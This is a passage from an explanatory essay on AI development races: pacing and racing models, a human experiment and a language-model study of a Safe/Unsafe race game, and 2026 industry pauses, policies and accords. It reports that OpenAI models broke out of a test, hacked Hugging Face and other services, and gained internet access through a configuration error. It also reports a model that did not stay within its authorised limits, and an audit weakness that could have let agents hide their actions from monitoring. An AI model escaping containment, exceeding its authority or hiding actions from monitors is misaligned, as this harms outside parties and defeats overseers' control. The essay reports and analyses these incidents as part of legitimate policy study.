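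Assuming that safety progresses at a fixed pace may make pauses look better or worse than they are. In the first example, level firms at a hazard of 0.2 pause only if they are at most 0.8 units above the frontier. If moving staff to safety during a pause doubled the frontier's speed until it caught up, they would pause from up to 1.6 units above it. If a pause instead halved the frontier's speed because safety researchers needed more advanced systems to study, the limit would be 0.4. As in the RAND model, disagreement about the danger can also start a race. If one firm puts the frontier higher than its rival does, what that firm considers pacing may look like racing to the rival.

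Firms that care about more than profit may be easier to restrain. Suppose that a disaster would cost each firm an additional K years of its profits at the time, because its managers care about the harm to others or to themselves. At a hazard of 0.05, joint racing would then be worth

(1 − 0.05 × K)/0.15

which is less than the 5 from pacing if K is above 5. The firms in the racing-only region could then keep to the frontier.

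A developer may also race for prestige, or because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race has no finishing line, so a firm that breaks an agreement always faces a rival that can race in response. If the first firm to reach some level of capability gained permanent control, a firm close to that level would not have to fear that response. Its rival would know this and might start racing well before either firm got there.

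## What people, language models and AI developers do in a race

The theory of races predicts that developers that fall behind will take more risks, that developers that can see each other will respond to each other's moves, and that all of them will slow down when the danger is great enough. Researchers have tested some of these predictions on people and on language models. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret because accidents, stock market listings and politics affected it at the same time.

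### A race between people

In economics experiments on contests, including Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), people often took more risk when it improved their standing, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. These findings fit the theory that people who are behind take more risk. But few of the experiments were races in which a risky move both brought a player closer to the finish and added to a growing danger. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), a repeated patent race, came closest to this design.

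Fernández Domingos and Han designed a race of this kind for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They paired people online and asked each to run a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier moves, positions and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

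The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. The drawback of Unsafe was that a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything, with probability

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback and kept the payments from each round.

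#### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. People who picked riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often in the race.

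Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player who wants only to earn as much as possible does better to match the rival when the maximum risk is 60 percent and to let it win when the maximum risk is 90 percent. A player who also always chooses Unsafe will tie and can expect 27.2 units at 60 percent, but only 6.8 at 90 percent. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on will lose by half a step, but will keep about 16.6 units in round payments at no risk.

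After seeing how the first two groups played, Fernández Domingos and Han added a third with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But they recruited this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent at 90 percent. The difference is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and account for paired players influencing each other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that personal danger restrains people in a race.

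#### Rivals' moves and falling behind

After their planned tests were unsuccessful, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploratory findings like these are more likely to be due to chance than the results of planned tests, because researchers who look for many patterns will usually find some.

In the main regressions, the best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had also chosen Safe (a log-odds difference of 0.607, p = 0.002). An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent.

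People therefore seem to play somewhat like the firms in a pacing equilibrium, which hold back as long as their rivals do. But some pairs may have chosen Unsafe more often throughout, which would also make one player's moves predict the other's. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows for this by giving each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient on the rival's move is only 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

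The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest regression, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Its coefficients imply the following changes for a player who is one step further behind:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% |
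| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% |

The effect after two Safe moves is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits how players began the race (p = 0.113). A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all situations shows no clear effect. So people may take more risk when they are behind after a cautious round, but the experiment does not show that falling behind makes people take more risk in general.

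The rules of the game make this effect hard to measure. Both players make the same number of moves, so the one who has chosen Unsafe more often is always ahead. People who like to choose Unsafe therefore tend to be leaders, which could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers for the same reason. This does not show that choosing Unsafe leads to higher earnings, because the setback could still take away everything a winner had earned.

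The experiment also limited the harm from a setback to the winner's own earnings, so the results cannot show what people would do if one player's recklessness could ruin both. The rules even encouraged players who were behind to gamble, because a player who kept choosing Unsafe and still lost faced no setback, whereas a developer that is losing an AI race can still cause a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

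In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game, each in 30 two-player races. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent, and three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

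The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The last row comes from a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
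| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. None of the five models in the table changed its behaviour as abruptly as the simulated players did between 60 and 90 percent.

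People also differed more from one another than the runs of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 human and model players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every run of Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. Some of this difference is to be expected, since the 340 people were separate decision-makers and the 60 runs all came from one model. Even so, it means that a model with the same average as people, such as GPT-5.4-nano, may be a poor substitute for them in a simulated race.

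#### Rivals, rank and instructions

Pham and colleagues also trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight in the predictions for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose moves depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. The predictions for people were not very accurate, so the rival's move explains only a small part of what they did.

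In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, as the theory of laggards predicts. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. Adding players did not steadily increase the risk that either model took. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. These races are a poor test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payments in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

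Instructions had a much larger effect than rank. In some races, Pham and colleagues told the models, on a six-level scale, how willing their company's chief executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk made almost no difference. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could therefore matter more than the structure of the race.

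The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story also changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points. The seven models in the main comparison did not include Qwen and may have understood the game better. Even so, it is safer to treat the results as a description of what these models did with particular instructions than as evidence of strategy.

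### Pauses after accidents

AI companies have more at stake than £2, and some of them slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice after its models escaped from restricted environments. In July, its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

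The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

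Tan's model of shared catastrophe predicts that an accident short of a global disaster will not slow developers down. OpenAI did slow down after its accidents, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, which is about accidents that show how terrible a disaster would be. OpenAI's accidents showed that its containment was worse than it had thought. The waiting rule for a lone developer explains the pauses better. If two weeks of work can remove a large risk, a developer should do that work whether or not it has rivals.

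Self-protection is an even simpler explanation. A developer whose agents hack other companies may face lawsuits and investigations, and may lose customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As with the setback in the laboratory race, the developer that causes this danger is exposed to it, so even a company that cared only about winning would want to reduce it. OpenAI denied that the August measures were simply a reaction to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it described them as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models become more capable.

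Neither pause looks like the pacing strategy, in which a firm's speed depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its own security, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. Until then, rivals that wanted to match OpenAI's speed would have had outdated information, though a delay that short would not undermine pacing at a moderate hazard.

#### A release withheld

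OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms launch too early when being first to market brings a large advantage. OpenAI's decision suggests that a few months' lead with Astra was worth less to it than avoiding the harm from a bad release. Ordinary commercial caution could also explain the decision, since customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its authority.

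Withholding a model from release may not slow development, because the company can still use it for its own research. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If companies keep such models to themselves, it becomes easier to secretly break an agreement to hold back.

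### Anthropic's policy and its delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, in which a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. It is less like pacing, where a small lead is easier to give up than a large one. The policy therefore makes most sense for a developer that expects its rivals to continue at full speed while it pauses. Revenue is another explanation. Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its sales, so a long pause would be expensive even if finishing first brought no special reward.

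On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

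Anthropic's delay, which no accident forced, is hard to explain with a model in which developers care only about rank. The waiting rule can explain it if Anthropic expects six weeks of safety work to reduce the risk enough. But the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects are continuing. The delay also benefits Anthropic itself. The company is moving sensitive models to isolated computers, where they are harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. It also announced the delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, when it could easily afford one and may have wanted to look responsible to its new shareholders.

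#### Leading by example

Amodei calls his theory about rivals the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice that job candidates like, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This would change rivals' incentives, because a careless company would find it harder to hire. The approach requires no agreement between companies and no government involvement. It should work best for visible practices that require little sacrifice, and a long pause would require a lot.

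Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei replies to such criticism that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it did not do the right thing, or had little choice.

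If Mowshowitz is right about second place, Anthropic could give up some speed without losing its influence on hiring. But a company far behind the leaders would probably attract fewer of the researchers whose choices put pressure on rivals.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. The statement describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

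Amodei made a similar appeal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

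These statements do not show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in either game they would welcome a slowdown that bound everyone. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would welcome one too.

How companies behave without enforcement is more informative, because only in a stag hunt might they slow down once they trusted each other. The largest developers kept launching new models in October and November, after the September statements. These launches are some evidence against a general slowdown, but they are poor evidence of how fast companies were training after September, because the models may have been trained earlier. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence for a slowdown, but it is too recent to show whether any rival will respond.

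*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing beyond this year while it continues its safety work. The delay should ease some of the pressure to show investors rapid growth, though a company may postpone a listing for other reasons.

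### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

- technical controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
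- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

Either game could produce this agreement. It includes no commitment to slow down, so a company can sign it without giving up its place in the race. For the same reason, Gan concludes that it leaves the incentive to race intact. Politics could also explain the agreement, since companies may prefer promises that they supervise themselves to laws that somebody else enforces, and the government wanted a light approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "self-policing". Five days later,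 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

The Accord may still prevent some accidents, since outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

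Outside evaluators could also support pacing if they told rivals how quickly each company was advancing. The Accord instead has them check whether safety controls work, so a company that secretly sped up could pass every audit.

#### Proposals for binding rules

By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. In the second part of his essay, he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Requiring this wait would delay every developer by about the same amount, so none would fall behind by complying. It would have the greatest effect if AI systems were doing much of the research, because it would delay each model's use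 in speeding up work on its successor.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. This resembles moving along the safety frontier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it shares the weakness that developers may disagree about where the frontier lies.

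David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments but that companies making many small, specialised models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

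Sacks's explanation fits the companies' behaviour, but it does not show that the rules would be bad for safety. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about how the number of firms affects safety, a rule that kept out competitors could make everyone safer even if its supporters wanted only to protect their profits. Polborn's model suggests the opposite. Exempting small developers from the most expensive requirements would answer part of Sacks's objection and would add little risk as long as their models stayed well behind the frontier. Ya Libnan reports that there were no new laws as of early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.
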